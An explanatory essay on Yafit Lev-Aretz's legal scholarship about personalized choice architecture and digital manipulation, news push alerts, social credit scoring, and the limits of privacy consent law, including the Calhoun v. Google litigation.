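# Yafit Lev-Aretz on regulating algorithmic nudging and digital manipulation

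## From ordinary nudges to personalized manipulation

Yafit Lev-Aretz is an associate professor of law at Baruch College's Zicklin School of Business in New York. She studies how firms use personal data and the design of apps and websites to steer people, and how the law should respond. Her biography at NYU, where she also teaches, lists "personalized choice architecture" among the subjects she has published on, but the long publication list on her Baruch profile includes no finished article under that title. The phrase builds on the nudge, an older idea from behavioral economics, and much of the careful work on how nudges go wrong comes from other scholars.

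### Nudges

Choice architecture is how options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. The behavioral economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They started from the idea that people make most everyday decisions fast, using unreliable mental shortcuts, and so depend heavily on cues from their surroundings. Camilleri and Larrick go a little further in *Choice Architecture*, arguing that the features surrounding a choice help to "construct" it.

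Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes behavior without banning options or significantly changing the incentives for choosing them. These limits distinguish nudges from ordinary regulation. The legal scholar Michal Lavi explains in *Evil Nudges* (2018) that a criminal penalty isn't a nudge because it gives people a strong incentive to avoid one option. A GPS is a nudge because the driver can ignore the suggested route without penalty.

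The standard example of a nudge is a default. An employer can ask new staff to sign up for a retirement plan, or it can enroll everybody and let people leave by filling in a form. The options are the same either way, but people tend to stay with whatever they start with, so more of them save under automatic enrollment.

Thaler and Sunstein defend deliberate nudging by arguing that somebody has to set the default anyway and no default is neutral, so the designer might as well pick the one that leaves people better off. They call this "libertarian paternalism". It is paternalistic because the designer steers people toward one option, and libertarian because anyone can opt out.

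Lavi complains that the literature dwells on well-meaning designers, though nothing in the definition of a nudge requires good intentions. One of her examples is a review website that makes users file each review under a category, and most of the categories are labels like "rip off" and "con artists." The menu makes nasty reviews more likely without requiring them. She calls designs like this "evil nudges" and wants tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to apply to them. Still, every visitor sees the same menu, and a journalist or a judge can see it too.

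### How a personalized nudge works

In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, a cafeteria manager can put healthy food at eye level because diners tend to take whatever is there. Daniel Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if someone rearranged the cafeteria for each diner. This would be impractical in a building, but apps do it routinely. Personalized choice architecture, the phrase Lev-Aretz uses, is choice architecture that software adjusts to each person using data about them.

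Suppose a shopping app is trying to sell a woman a pair of running shoes. The app first records what she looks at, how long she stays, when she opens it and which ads she taps. The company may also be able to add records of her card purchases in physical shops. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, stress that people give off most of this information just by going about their day.

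Next, a model predicts how she will respond to different approaches. It can do this even if she has revealed little, because it also draws on patterns in the behavior of millions of other people. Susser and his co-authors cite research by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who inferred people's political views, sexual orientation and drug use from Facebook "likes" alone. Models may be able to predict mood too. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "a failure." Facebook denied offering tools to target ads that way, but did not deny that it could.

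Then the software adjusts the interface. If the model predicts that the woman buys things late on Sunday evenings, the software sends her the notification then. It might mention that two friends own the shoes, or show a countdown to the end of an offer.

Finally, the app measures what she does. Companies commonly run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a screen to different groups and compare the responses. Whether she buys the shoes or swipes the message away, the app uses the result to make its next prediction, and the cycle starts again. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has pointed out that a firm can also use nudges to get people to disclose more than they meant to, then use the disclosures to improve the nudges. Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, calls the whole cycle "hypernudging."

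The evidence that personalized manipulation works is patchier than the rhetoric suggests. Susser and his co-authors cite one set of experiments, by Sandra Matz and colleagues, in which ads matched to people's psychological profiles changed how often they clicked and bought. They write that it seems incontrovertible that the efforts of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that built personality profiles of American voters from Facebook data, "worked, at some level," but concede that how effective the firm was remains a mystery. The concession is the safer statement, since ads that change clicks and purchases may not change votes. Their argument doesn't depend on the Cambridge Analytica case.

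Even a modest effect matters more once the design is personal, because the safeguards around an ordinary nudge weaken. Everyone in the cafeteria sees the same counter, so diners can discuss the layout and a critic can photograph it. Users of a personalized app have no common version to compare. A user who suspects that the app is pushing her toward something can't confirm it by looking at a friend's phone, and her own app may look different tomorrow because the design also changes between visits.

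Thaler and Sunstein mostly imagined designers working for the chooser's benefit, but a company that designs a screen often makes money when users choose a particular option. Susser gives the example of the fitness app Garmin Connect. When the app detects that a user has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline next to a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits." One of the ten is a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep program, which the user probably reads as health advice.

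### When a nudge becomes manipulation

None of this makes personalization wrong in itself. A single default savings rate will suit some employees badly, and Camilleri and Larrick list the need for customized choice architecture among the field's open challenges. Some criterion is needed to distinguish the tailored savings plan from the disguised ad.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence by whether the influence is hidden. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late hours mean more commissions, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, since the staff can weigh what she offers and say no. If she threatens to fire anyone who leaves early, she is coercing them, but they still know why they stayed. If she is bluffing and has no authority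 to fire anyone, she is manipulating them, because they base their decision on a false belief that she planted.

The bluff is a lie, but Susser and colleagues think a true statement can also manipulate if someone places it to exploit a bias the target isn't aware of. They define manipulation as intentionally imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Manipulators usually do this by exploiting a weakness, and targeting a particular individual makes the practice more effective and more worrying, but only the hiddenness is strictly necessary.

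Scholars dispute this test. Sunstein prefers to ask whether an influence sufficiently engages people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He thinks "hidden" is too vague, and asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues say it need not, because smokers already have a roughly correct idea of why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to add them, to move people from smoking to drinking, that idea would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. On their account, an influence is hidden when people are unaware of it or when it defeats the assumptions they normally rely on to make sense of what they see. This seems a better test than Sunstein's for personalized design, since a user may reflect on a message at length without learning why she received it or why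 it arrived when it did.

Some old-fashioned nudges also count as manipulative under this test. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) accept nutrition labels because they help people think, but call the cafeteria layout "plausibly manipulative" because it works outside the diner's awareness. They add that a manipulative practice might still be justified, since a larger benefit could outweigh its harm.

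Susser and colleagues are concerned with harm to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own choices for reasons she recognizes as hers. Philosophers often split autonomy into two conditions. Competency is the ability to think through a decision and act on it, and authenticity is the ability to stand behind one's own values and motives on reflection. Hidden influence threatens both, because it can lead people toward ends they didn't choose and make them act for reasons that aren't really theirs, even when the outcome is good. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight because of secret tinkering would be glad to lose the habit but, Susser and colleagues suggest, disturbed by how it happened.

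On this view, the underlying problem is interference with a person's decision, and lost money is a result of it. A consumer law that refunds the $40 for the sleep program doesn't address that interference. The same view also covers politics, since elections are supposed to register what voters themselves decided.

### A test case: Uber's messages to drivers

The ride-hailing company Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it can't order them to keep working. It benefits from having plenty of cars and short waits, even though drivers do best when cars are scarce and fares surge. When drivers tried to log off, the app would show them messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The figure was arbitrary, but the message appealed to people's well-documented preoccupation with reaching goals.

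Susser and colleagues conclude that this is not manipulation. It exploits a weakness, but it isn't significantly targeted or hidden, because drivers can see that Uber wants them to drive more. They are more critical of Uber's "heat maps," which mixed current demand with predicted demand and so misled drivers about where higher fares were available.

The verdict on the earnings message is a little generous, because drivers can see the push but many may not realize that the target is meaningless. But the standard applied to the cigarette packs requires only a rough understanding, which most drivers probably have.

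In a second version of the example, Uber ties the earnings targets to the driver's bills, so that the message appears when the driver is desperate for money, and the driver doesn't know this. Manipulation is now a real worry. The words on the screen could be identical in both versions, but the data behind the message is different, and neither the driver nor anybody looking over the driver's shoulder can see that data.

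Susser and colleagues accept that it is hard to prove a particular driver was manipulated. Strictly speaking, manipulation has occurred only if it affected her decision-making, and evidence of that is often unavailable. She might have taken another ride anyway. They therefore suggest examining the company's practice instead. An investigator can ask whether the company tried to conceal what it was doing, whether it designed the message to exploit a weakness, and how finely it targeted people. A practice counts as manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation, whether or not it succeeds every time.

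This is a large improvement for a regulator, because companies keep design documents and test results, while users keep no record of their own deliberations. But the definition requires somebody to intend the hiding, and software that tries a thousand timings and keeps the most profitable one could settle on people's worst evenings without any employee having picked them. The "reasonable person" wording could resolve this, since people at the company chose the goal, supplied the data and decided what to tell users, and they could have foreseen the result. The paper doesn't develop this argument, however, and a company's lawyers would certainly argue that nobody intended the hiding.

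### Lev-Aretz's own record

Lev-Aretz knew this account before it appeared in print. In a note on the first page of *Online Manipulation*, the authors thank her and four other scholars in particular for comments. This doesn't show that she accepts the hidden-influence test, since people often comment on drafts they disagree with.

Lev-Aretz came to the subject from intellectual property. After a first law degree at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, a master's at Columbia and a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, she held a fellowship at Columbia's Kernochan Center, where she analyzed online practices under copyright and trademark law. She then became a fellow at NYU's Information Law Institute. The Tow Center's biography, *Yafit Lev-Aretz*, from shortly before she joined Zicklin in fall 2018, describes her as studying the rules that private entities set for themselves and "the legal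 vacuum they create," and lists "choice architecture in the age of big data" as a special interest. These interests are related because a company that designs a screen for millions of people is also setting terms for them, usually without any legislature having reviewed the design.

Lev-Aretz gave a talk called "Personalized Choice Architecture" at least three times. The first was at the University of Haifa on November 27, 2018. The program for that conference, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *AI* (2018), lists her in a session on predictive policing and national security, an unusual placement for the topic. She gave the talk again at Baruch in March 2019 and at an online Cornell Tech workshop on digital manipulation in October 2020.

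Her profile also lists two presentations of a later work in progress, "Humanized Choice Architecture," at a Cornell Tech workshop on digital manipulation and at a meeting of the Academy of Legal Studies in Business in San Diego. The profile gives no reliable date for either. The change of one word in the title might mean that she had moved from describing the problem to proposing a fix, but this is a guess.

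Her opinion pieces were published faster. In 2016 she wrote "Don't Let Facebook Likes Sway Credit Decisions" for the trade paper American Banker. In 2017 she wrote two pieces for the technology news site TechCrunch, "Free choice must be free" and another whose title likens tech giants to governments. TechCrunch published "Facebook and the perils of a personalized choice architecture," the piece closest to her talks, in 2018. Her finished academic work on steering people covers narrower cases, including the news alerts that publishers send to phones.

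## How news alerts and social scores steer people

### News alerts

A push notification is a message that an app sends to a phone unprompted, usually a line or two on the lock screen. News publishers like these alerts partly because they restore some of the direct contact with readers that publishers lost to Facebook. In 2017 a guest on the Boston radio station WBUR explained that people used to buy a newspaper and read whatever headlines it had, whereas on Facebook they click a headline without first noticing who published it.

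Lev-Aretz studied these alerts with Madelyn Sanfilippo, then a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. *Pushing News Agendas*, the Tow Center's outline of their project, lists six questions, including how an outlet's partisan views affect the alerts it sends and how far publishers personalize them. Their preliminary paper, "Breaking News" (2017), compared reporting on President Nixon's firing of the special prosecutor Archibald Cox with reporting on President Trump's firing of the FBI director James Comey. Because the firings were more than forty years apart, the comparison can illustrate how news delivery has changed, but it can't isolate how alerts affect readers.

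The second paper, *Topic polarization and push notifications* (2019), is more systematic. Lev-Aretz and Sanfilippo ran sentiment analysis on archived Breaking News App alerts about disasters, gun violence and terrorism, using software to score the wording for emotion and subjectivity. They found that partisan outlets emphasized different stories and used heated language about different kinds of event. The subjectivity of the wording also varied with the type of story. The outlets put the same event into different categories, so one might present an attack as gun violence and another as terrorism. In a talk reported in CITP's *Do Mobile News Alerts Undermine Media's Role in Democracy?*, Sanfilippo added that the same publisher often sent different headlines to different platforms.

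Sentiment scores are a rough measure of news alerts. An alert gives the software very few words to score, and an accurate alert about a massacre will contain negative words. Comparing outlets helps, at least when they are covering the same event.

The larger limit is that the study measured what publishers sent, not how readers reacted. It can show that outlets frame the news differently, but not that the framing changed what readers believed or did. Most of the research on alerts has the same gap. In 2017 the Columbia Journalism Review published an analysis of 2,578 alerts, and Wheatley and Ferrer-Conill (2021), in *The Temporal Nature of Mobile Push Notification Alerts*, collected 7,092 from 34 news organizations in nine European countries. Both examined when and how outlets send alerts. Reactions are harder to measure, and the Engaging News Project points out in *Mobile News Notifications*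 that newsrooms know how many people allow alerts but can't always track whether an alert brings anyone to the app.

### Different alerts for different cities

Comparing outlets reveals little about personalization, the subject of Lev-Aretz's talks. She and Sanfilippo addressed it in *News coverage gets geo-fragmented*, a short Nieman Lab piece in which they predicted "gerrymandered news coverage" of the 2020 presidential election. Their main example is the August 2018 primaries for governor of Florida. The morning after the vote, NBC News told users in Miami that Ron DeSantis had won the Republican primary and would face the Democrat Andrew Gillum. Users in Orlando and Tallahassee got "Andrew Gillum wins Florida Democratic governor primary." A national alert that afternoon named both men and their backers, Bernie Sanders for Gillum and Donald Trump for DeSantis.

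Sanfilippo and Lev-Aretz write that people in some places heard about only one party's candidate. This is true of Orlando and Tallahassee, but the Miami alert named both candidates, so the example is a bit weaker than it sounds. Their worry is still reasonable, because many people never tap an alert and so read nothing beyond the local version. If voters in one city keep seeing one candidate's name, that could affect name recognition there.

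The practice was also rare in political news. In their 2018 research, the pair found hundreds of location-based alerts in a few states. They call these alerts "a very small subset" of the total, and they thought some were harmless and useful. They also concede that other researchers had cast doubt on how much filter bubbles, where people see mainly what suits them, distort people's view of the news.

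Personalization by behavior comes closer to what Lev-Aretz means by personalized choice architecture. According to CITP, she and Sanfilippo found that some publishers adjusted messages to a person's assumed reading level. They also found evidence of tailoring based on personal information that readers had never given the publisher. At many publishers, the business side made decisions about personalization. Sending Orlando news to readers in Orlando is hardly hidden, but readers can't tell from an alert that it has been tailored in these other ways, which matters if manipulation means hidden influence.

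Alerts have since spread well beyond breaking news. In a 2018 Columbia Journalism Review follow-up on coverage of migrant families separated at the US border, more than a quarter of the alerts were analysis, general items or first-hand accounts. Siegler's *Who Watches the Push Men?* quotes a report that BBC alerts reach as many as 7 million people and that political parties were trying hard to influence them during a UK election. The parties valued these mass alerts for their reach, and the alerts didn't need to be tailored to be useful to them.

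### What a lender reads in a list of friends

Lev-Aretz's work on credit concerns steering that needs no message. With Nizan Geslevich Packin, another law professor at the City University of New York, she studied lenders who judge applicants by their online contacts and behavior. Packin and Lev-Aretz (2016) call this practice "social credit" in *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked*. They mean private lending, not the Chinese government's program of the same name.

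Lenders had a decent reason to try social scoring. By a federal count that the article cites, about 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19 million had records that nobody could score. Such people struggle to get a mortgage or a car loan, and many borrow from payday lenders. The theory was that someone whose friends repay their debts will probably repay her own.

Lenddo, a Hong Kong startup, asked loan applicants for access to their social media profiles. It used what it found to calculate a score, then used the score to decide whether to grant the loan and on what terms. At one stage it also checked applicants' messages for shared slang, as a sign of affinity. If a borrower failed to pay, her friends' Lenddo scores could fall as well. Facebook patented a cruder method, in which the lender averages the credit ratings of an applicant's contacts and rejects her if the average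 is below a minimum, even if her own record is spotless.

Packin and Lev-Aretz expect practical borrowers who understand this to drop contacts who have gone bankrupt, lost their jobs or live in a poor neighborhood. These borrowers might also avoid making such friends offline. Someone who cared more about privacy would stay off social networks and accept a worse rate, which mostly rich people can afford to do. Many others would do nothing, because they were lazy or didn't understand the system. A person with bad prospects might try to hide by staying offline, but once people with good prospects volunteer their data, lenders treat withholding it as a bad sign. The legal scholar Scott Peppet calls this "unraveling."

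When a lender's formula takes a borrower's friends into account, the prospect of a cheaper loan is a real incentive, not a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. It needn't be manipulation either, because a borrower who drops a friend to save on interest knows why she did it. But the formula has still affected a part of her life that has nothing to do with the loan.

The prediction comes from law and economics, and the article has no data on borrowers who dropped friends. Its evidence comes from hiring and college admissions. In one survey, 40 percent of job seekers had altered their social media presence, and in another, about 12 percent of college applicants had deleted accounts or planned to. These figures support only the milder part of the prediction, since deleting a party photo is a much smaller step than dropping a cousin who went bankrupt. The prediction is also in some tension with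 the article's criticism that scoring formulas are secret, because people can't adapt precisely to a formula they can't see. They may know only that friends count, in which case they might drop far more friends than the formula rewards, or not bother.

### Who gets hurt

Packin and Lev-Aretz think the borrower herself has only a weak privacy complaint. She applied for the loan, knew what the lender wanted and traded her data for a better rate, and they accept that trade on grounds of freedom of contract. Lev-Aretz has since become much more skeptical of consent.

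A lender with full access to a borrower's social media account can read posts that the borrower's friends meant for people they know. The lender can do this without the friends' consent, and may keep what it learns until they apply for loans of their own. This objection is based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. People who post holiday photos for their friends, for example, don't expect a loan officer to use them to rank somebody else.

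The authors admit that this argument would fade if social credit became common, because people would come to expect it. That is awkward for a privacy theory, since lenders could make the practice acceptable just by doing enough of it.

Their argument about segregation gets stronger as the practice spreads. If enough people cut their risky contacts, the poor would be left connected mainly to one another and would lose the acquaintances who pass on useful information and help people move up. Old ties would also be a liability. Federal law keeps most negative information off a credit report after seven years, but no such limit would apply to a friendship from elementary school with someone who is now bankrupt.

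The article warns of "a second-generation separate-but-equal regime," which is overstated for something a handful of startups were doing. Yanhao Wei and colleagues, economists cited in the article, also expected online friends to become more alike in social and economic standing, but thought it unclear how large the effect would be or whether it would outweigh the gains in credit.

### The right to be unnetworked

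Packin and Lev-Aretz consider two existing tools, disclosure rules and discrimination law, and reject both. Disclosure rules would require lenders to tell borrowers what information they looked at, but people already get long disclosures about mortgages and payday loans and make poor use of them. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, discrimination law can reach a practice that harms a protected group even without intent. But to prove disparate impact by an algorithm, a plaintiff might need the source code and the programmers' logs, which companies guard as trade secrets.

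So they propose a limited "right to be unnetworked." Despite the name, it is mainly a prohibition on lenders, modeled on the federal restrictions on using medical information in credit decisions. A lender could not obtain or use information about an applicant's social ties to judge whether she is creditworthy, with five exceptions:

- The information concerns people who are guaranteeing the loan.
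- Another law requires the lender to use it.
- The lender runs a special program, under a written plan, for people with little or no credit history.
- The lender needs it to prevent or detect fraud.
- The borrower formally asks the lender to consider it, and it can only help her.

A lender that received such information without asking for it would break the rule only by using it outside these exceptions. The proposal is stricter about data on the borrower's contacts, which no lender could analyze, use or store independently of the borrower's own data. In ordinary lending, the proposal would forbid the method in Facebook's patent.

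Lenders can reasonably object that if a friend list predicts repayment, ignoring it makes lending less accurate. This also hurts careful people with no credit history whose friends might have helped them get a loan. Packin and Lev-Aretz grant that social credit makes financial sense, but answer that society already rejects some financially sensible policies for other reasons. Lenders would like to know whether an applicant is terminally ill, but the law mostly stops them from using that information. In 2008, Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. Similarly, an airline in Samoa charged passengers by weight, but few others have adopted the practice.

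These precedents show that a society can refuse useful information, but not that it should refuse this kind. The comparison is also imperfect, since people can, up to a point, choose their friends but not their genes. That difference strengthens the argument against scoring friendships. People can drop a friend to get a cheaper loan, so scoring friendships could do damage that scoring genes would not. The drawbacks of a ban also depend on how useful the data is. Wei and colleagues found its effect on accuracy ambiguous, and some lenders had begun to doubt it by 2016.

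The exceptions look like the weaker part of the proposal. The exception for special programs covers students, immigrants, the elderly and people on low incomes, the customers social lenders were built to serve, so the right would protect them least. The exception for borrowers who ask could bring unraveling back. Packin and Lev-Aretz reply that lenders would be barred from drawing negative inferences about anyone who doesn't ask. But if low-risk borrowers ask and get a discount, the remaining borrowers are riskier on average, and the lender can raise its standard rate without inferring anything about a particular person. Packin and Lev-Aretz present the proposal as a first attempt and invite others to refine the list.

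### Social scoring since 2016

The journalist Wendy Grossman heard the pair present the idea at a workshop in March 2016 and called it "intriguing" in *Don't stand so close to me* (Grossman, 2016). By then the industry was already backing away from social credit. Lenddo had stopped lending and was selling its scoring to other businesses. LendUp, an American lender that had experimented with social data, said it kept the data out of its lending decisions because the law was unclear. The expectation in the article that social credit would move from the fringe to mainstream lenders looked doubtful almost from the start.

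Social data survived as one input among many. Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, describe credit products that draw on social media activity and college grades, and report that at least one company uses SAT scores. A right limited to social ties would not cover grades or test scores.

Packin and Lev-Aretz also broadened their subject. The title of their 2020 handbook chapter, as Baruch College lists it, refers to "profiling, ranking, and assessment" and does not mention loans. By 2024 they were writing about decentralized finance, in which software on a blockchain does the work of a bank. In *Decentralized credit scoring* (2024), they explain that these platforms calculate scores automatically and can combine blockchain records with ordinary credit reports and social media information. The outside data arrives through feeds called oracles, which Packin and Lev-Aretz identify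 as a new source of error and bias.

In a companion article, *Crypto-Native Credit Score*, Packin and Lev-Aretz (2024) still describe pressure to change one's conduct for a score, but it now concerns how people handle money. They warn that lending platforms may require borrowers to put up more collateral than the loan is worth in order to build a credit history. Their remedy has also changed, and they now want the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, to oversee these scores and the online influencers who shape people's investment choices.

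## Why she thinks privacy law and consent fall short

Lev-Aretz has argued for years that privacy law is poorly suited to regulating personalized steering, even though the steering depends on personal data. Her reasons have changed over time. In 2018 she thought people were using the word "privacy" for too many different things. By 2025 her main objection was to consent, which American privacy law relies on to make data collection legitimate.

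### The human element

In October 2018, a month before she first gave her talk on personalized choice architecture, Lev-Aretz presented "Privacy and the Human Element" to a research group at NYU. She proposed that a privacy violation requires one person to watch another. She published the argument in 2022 as "Nobody is Watching Me," in the Virginia Journal of Law and Technology.

Kyung Song, a law student, wrote up the talk for NYU JIPEL, the law school's journal of intellectual property and entertainment law. Lev-Aretz distinguished three cases:

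- No human is involved. An algorithm collects data points on many individuals, and there is no privacy violation.
- A human is at one end. Someone puts an Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in her bedroom, where it collects data about her and analyzes it. This isn't a privacy violation either.
- Humans are at both ends. A Facebook employee uses the company's data to stalk women. This may be a privacy violation, depending on the context.

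The first two cases are not clearly distinct, since the data points in the first also come from people. Presumably the algorithm in the first case analyzes many people's data together, whereas Alexa analyzes one person. The difference matters little, because Lev-Aretz counts neither case as a violation.

She used these cases to explain the privacy paradox, the gap between the concern people express about privacy and how little they act on it. When people say they care about privacy, she suggested, they are imagining another person looking at them. When they use an app, they assume that only an algorithm will process their data, as a data point and without identifying them. She asked whether you would put a human in your bedroom instead of an Alexa. Most people presumably wouldn't. If she is right, the paradox disappears, because people are talking about human observers when they express concern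 and dealing with what they take to be only an algorithm when they use an app.

Lev-Aretz also had strategic reasons for the narrow definition. She thought it would be easier to explain to people exhausted by privacy warnings, and that it would stop privacy from crowding out other worries about information.

### Steering with nobody watching

Suppose the shopping app from the running-shoes example times its messages to the woman's habits without any employee looking at her file. With a human at only one end, her privacy is intact under the 2018 definition. The same would be true of an Uber driver whose app tied its earnings messages to her unpaid bills.

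Lev-Aretz may still consider such software harmful. Baruch College lists the 2022 article's full subtitle as "Towards Human-Centric Privacy and Humanless Information Protection," which implies one set of rules for people watching people and another for data that only machines handle. The shopping app would come under the second. To limit steering, those rules would have to cover what software may infer about a person and what it may do with the inference.

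There is a good argument for separating manipulation from privacy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is harmful because it interferes with someone's decision, and software can do this without anybody seeing her data. On their account, a rule about who may look at the data would not address the harm.

But the separation is hard to maintain in practice. The Facebook employee could stalk women only because Facebook's software had already collected their data. Song suggests treating a human at one end as a first step toward humans at both, and mentions Ashley Madison, the dating site for people seeking affairs, whose user records hackers published in 2015. A law that applied only once a person looked at the records would have come too late for those users.

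Song also offers a different explanation of the paradox. People feel uncomfortable when a person watches them somewhere they expect privacy, and the discomfort is a sign that something is wrong. A machine doesn't provoke this discomfort, so they may wrongly conclude that there is no harm. If Song is right, people are making a mistake rather than using a narrower concept of privacy, and a definition based on their behavior would write that mistake into law. This objection is serious, especially for hidden influence, since the woman with the shopping app can hardly object to timing she doesn't know about.

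More recent evidence also favors an explanation based on what people don't know. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reports an online field experiment and attributes the seemingly inconsistent behavior to "structural uncertainty about risk." People can be unsure how risky it is to hand over their data without having decided that being watched by a machine doesn't matter. The two explanations could still overlap, because the absence of a visible watcher may be one reason the risk is hard to judge.

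Lev-Aretz later used a much broader idea of privacy. In *Privacy as a Matter of Public Health* (2024), she and Aileen Nielsen describe the current privacy crisis as one of "both information and decision privacy." Decisional privacy is freedom from interference in one's own decisions, as distinct from control over information. The shopping app could violate it even if no employee ever saw the woman's data. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen look to public health for a way to reconcile the competing definitions of privacy rather than choosing one.

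So software that Lev-Aretz placed outside privacy in 2018 can fall inside it in 2024. She may have changed her mind, or she may have accepted a wider vocabulary for a joint project. The wider vocabulary makes it unclear what the crisis consists of. To describe it, Lev-Aretz and Nielsen quote a paragraph generated by ChatGPT, which covers data collection, targeted advertising, surveillance and breaches but doesn't mention interference with people's decisions. They acknowledge that many people dispute whether there is a crisis, and argue that even a skeptic could prefer a different way of regulating.

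### Notice and consent

Under notice and consent, a firm discloses its data practices and the user agrees to them. Lev-Aretz was fairly comfortable with this kind of bargain in 2016, when she and Packin accepted that a borrower could trade her own data for a cheaper loan. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen now reject such bargains as a general model.

In "Privacy Notice and the Blame Game" (2025), Lev-Aretz and Nielsen argue that the law absolves companies of accountability by expecting consumers to find their way through a maze of data practices and privacy policies. A company can answer almost any complaint by pointing out that the user agreed. They compare this defense to tobacco companies' talk of smokers' informed choices. Users have to protect themselves through a long series of small decisions, each of which seems too minor to spend much time on.

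Consent is also a weak defense against steering because the company usually designs the screen on which people give it. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran a field experiment that randomly varied the banners asking visitors to accept cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a browser. They found that hiding an option behind extra clicks pushed many users toward options that were easier to reach. A company can therefore use choice architecture to get permission to collect data, and then use the data to personalize the choice architecture.

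The same experiment also gives a reason not to dismiss consent entirely. Even when the design didn't push them, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. Some probably wanted the banner to go away, but others may not have minded the tracking.

### "I agree" and the Google Chrome case

In a 2025 opinion piece for The Hill, *Clicking ‘I agree’ online lets data in and keeps lawyers out*, Lev-Aretz writes that online privacy law rests on the legal fiction that people who click "I agree" have understood and accepted what comes next. In reality, they are distracted, rarely read the policies and often couldn't understand them if they did. Courts accept the click as consent anyway, but when users try to sue together, she argues, courts ask what each of them saw and understood.

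Her example is a lawsuit by users of Chrome, Google's web browser. Google said in its Chrome privacy notice that the browser wouldn't send Google the personal information it stored unless the user turned on "sync," which saves the data to a Google account. The plaintiffs hadn't turned it on, but they alleged that Chrome sent Google their browsing history, IP addresses and cookie identifiers anyway.

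Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first ruled for Google without a trial. She reasoned that Google collected this data regardless of browser, so its general privacy policy applied instead of the Chrome notice, and that the plaintiffs had consented. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed her in *Calhoun v. Google, LLC*. It held that she should have asked whether a reasonable user reading the various disclosures would think they were consenting. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief in the case, wanted the court to go further and hold that users who declined to sync hadn't consented (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Revives Case Challenging Google’s Bait-and-Switch Data Practices*, 2024).

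The case went back to Gonzalez Rogers, who had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of millions of other Chrome users. She refused in June 2025, in the Northern District of California's *Calhoun v. Google LLC* (2025). In a class action for damages, the questions that class members share must outweigh the questions particular to each of them. Google's defense was implied consent, which depends on what each user actually understood. It pointed to five places where users might have learned about the data collection:

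- its general privacy policy, which it said had more than 225 million views between March 2018 and July 2020
- an agreement it had shown to tens of millions of existing account holders, about 89 percent of whom accepted
- another agreement for people opening new accounts
- articles in its help center
- disclosures on other companies' websites that use Google's services

Gonzalez Rogers concluded that different users had seen different combinations of these and might have understood them differently. She found it "hard to envision how this issue could be tried globally."

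Lev-Aretz uses the phrase "privacy law's great bait-and-switch" to describe how users were treated as all the same when they clicked "I agree" but as too different to challenge the agreement together.

The criticism is partly right. Gonzalez Rogers didn't hold in the June 2025 ruling that everyone had consented, so the contradiction appears only alongside her earlier ruling, in which she found consent by reading Google's documents. Lev-Aretz doesn't mention that the Ninth Circuit had overturned the earlier ruling. She accepts that the refusal to certify a class fits established law. The refusal also has some merit, because some Chrome users may have known exactly what Google was collecting, and a successful class action could pay them too.

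The incentive the ruling creates is a better reason to worry. Google benefited because its information was scattered across five sources, so no one could assume that any two users had read the same things. A company with a single clear notice would find it harder to argue that its users understood the notice differently. The law of consent would then reward companies for spreading their disclosures around, even though it is meant to inform people.

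The dispute also depends on which kind of consent matters. Because a "reasonable user" is hypothetical, a court could answer the question once for everybody. Implied consent, however, depends on what real people believe, and Gonzalez Rogers held that the Ninth Circuit's decision hadn't ruled it out as a defense. As long as companies can use that defense, winning the argument about the reasonable user may not help a group of plaintiffs much.

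Lev-Aretz argues that without class actions, users hardly enforce privacy law. People almost never sue individually over privacy, because the harms are small for each person, spread across many, and hard to value in dollars. Her examples include algorithmic decisions that quietly discriminate and ads targeted so closely that they feel invasive. Personalized steering would be at least as hard to litigate one person at a time, as the Uber example suggests.

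She claims that courts increasingly use click-through consent to defeat privacy class actions. Later events support her, in a sense. The Chrome users failed to get a quick appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chrome Users Won’t See Quick Review of Class Status Denial* (2025). In June 2026 another judge, Trina Thompson, refused to certify a class in a suit over trackers on Capital One's website, finding that consent would require individual proof, according to Bloomberg Law's *Capital One Defeats Class Certification in Online Tracker Suit* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers had reached the same conclusion about damages in two other cases against Google. All four rulings come from one federal district, and three come from one judge. The district includes much of Silicon Valley, so its rulings matter more than most, but they don't establish a national trend.

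Lev-Aretz wants to drop the fiction of consent altogether and base privacy protection on power, context and social expectations. If legislators won't do that, she wants courts at least to stop considering context only when it helps companies. This is more of a direction than a rule. The legal scholars Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu are more definite. They regard most privacy policies as little more than "pseudo-contract" and think courts shouldn't treat them as binding. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, a reply to their work, endorses this proposal. Companies can also shift the social expectations that Lev-Aretz wants to rely on, a problem she and Packin admitted with social credit.

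### Privacy agents

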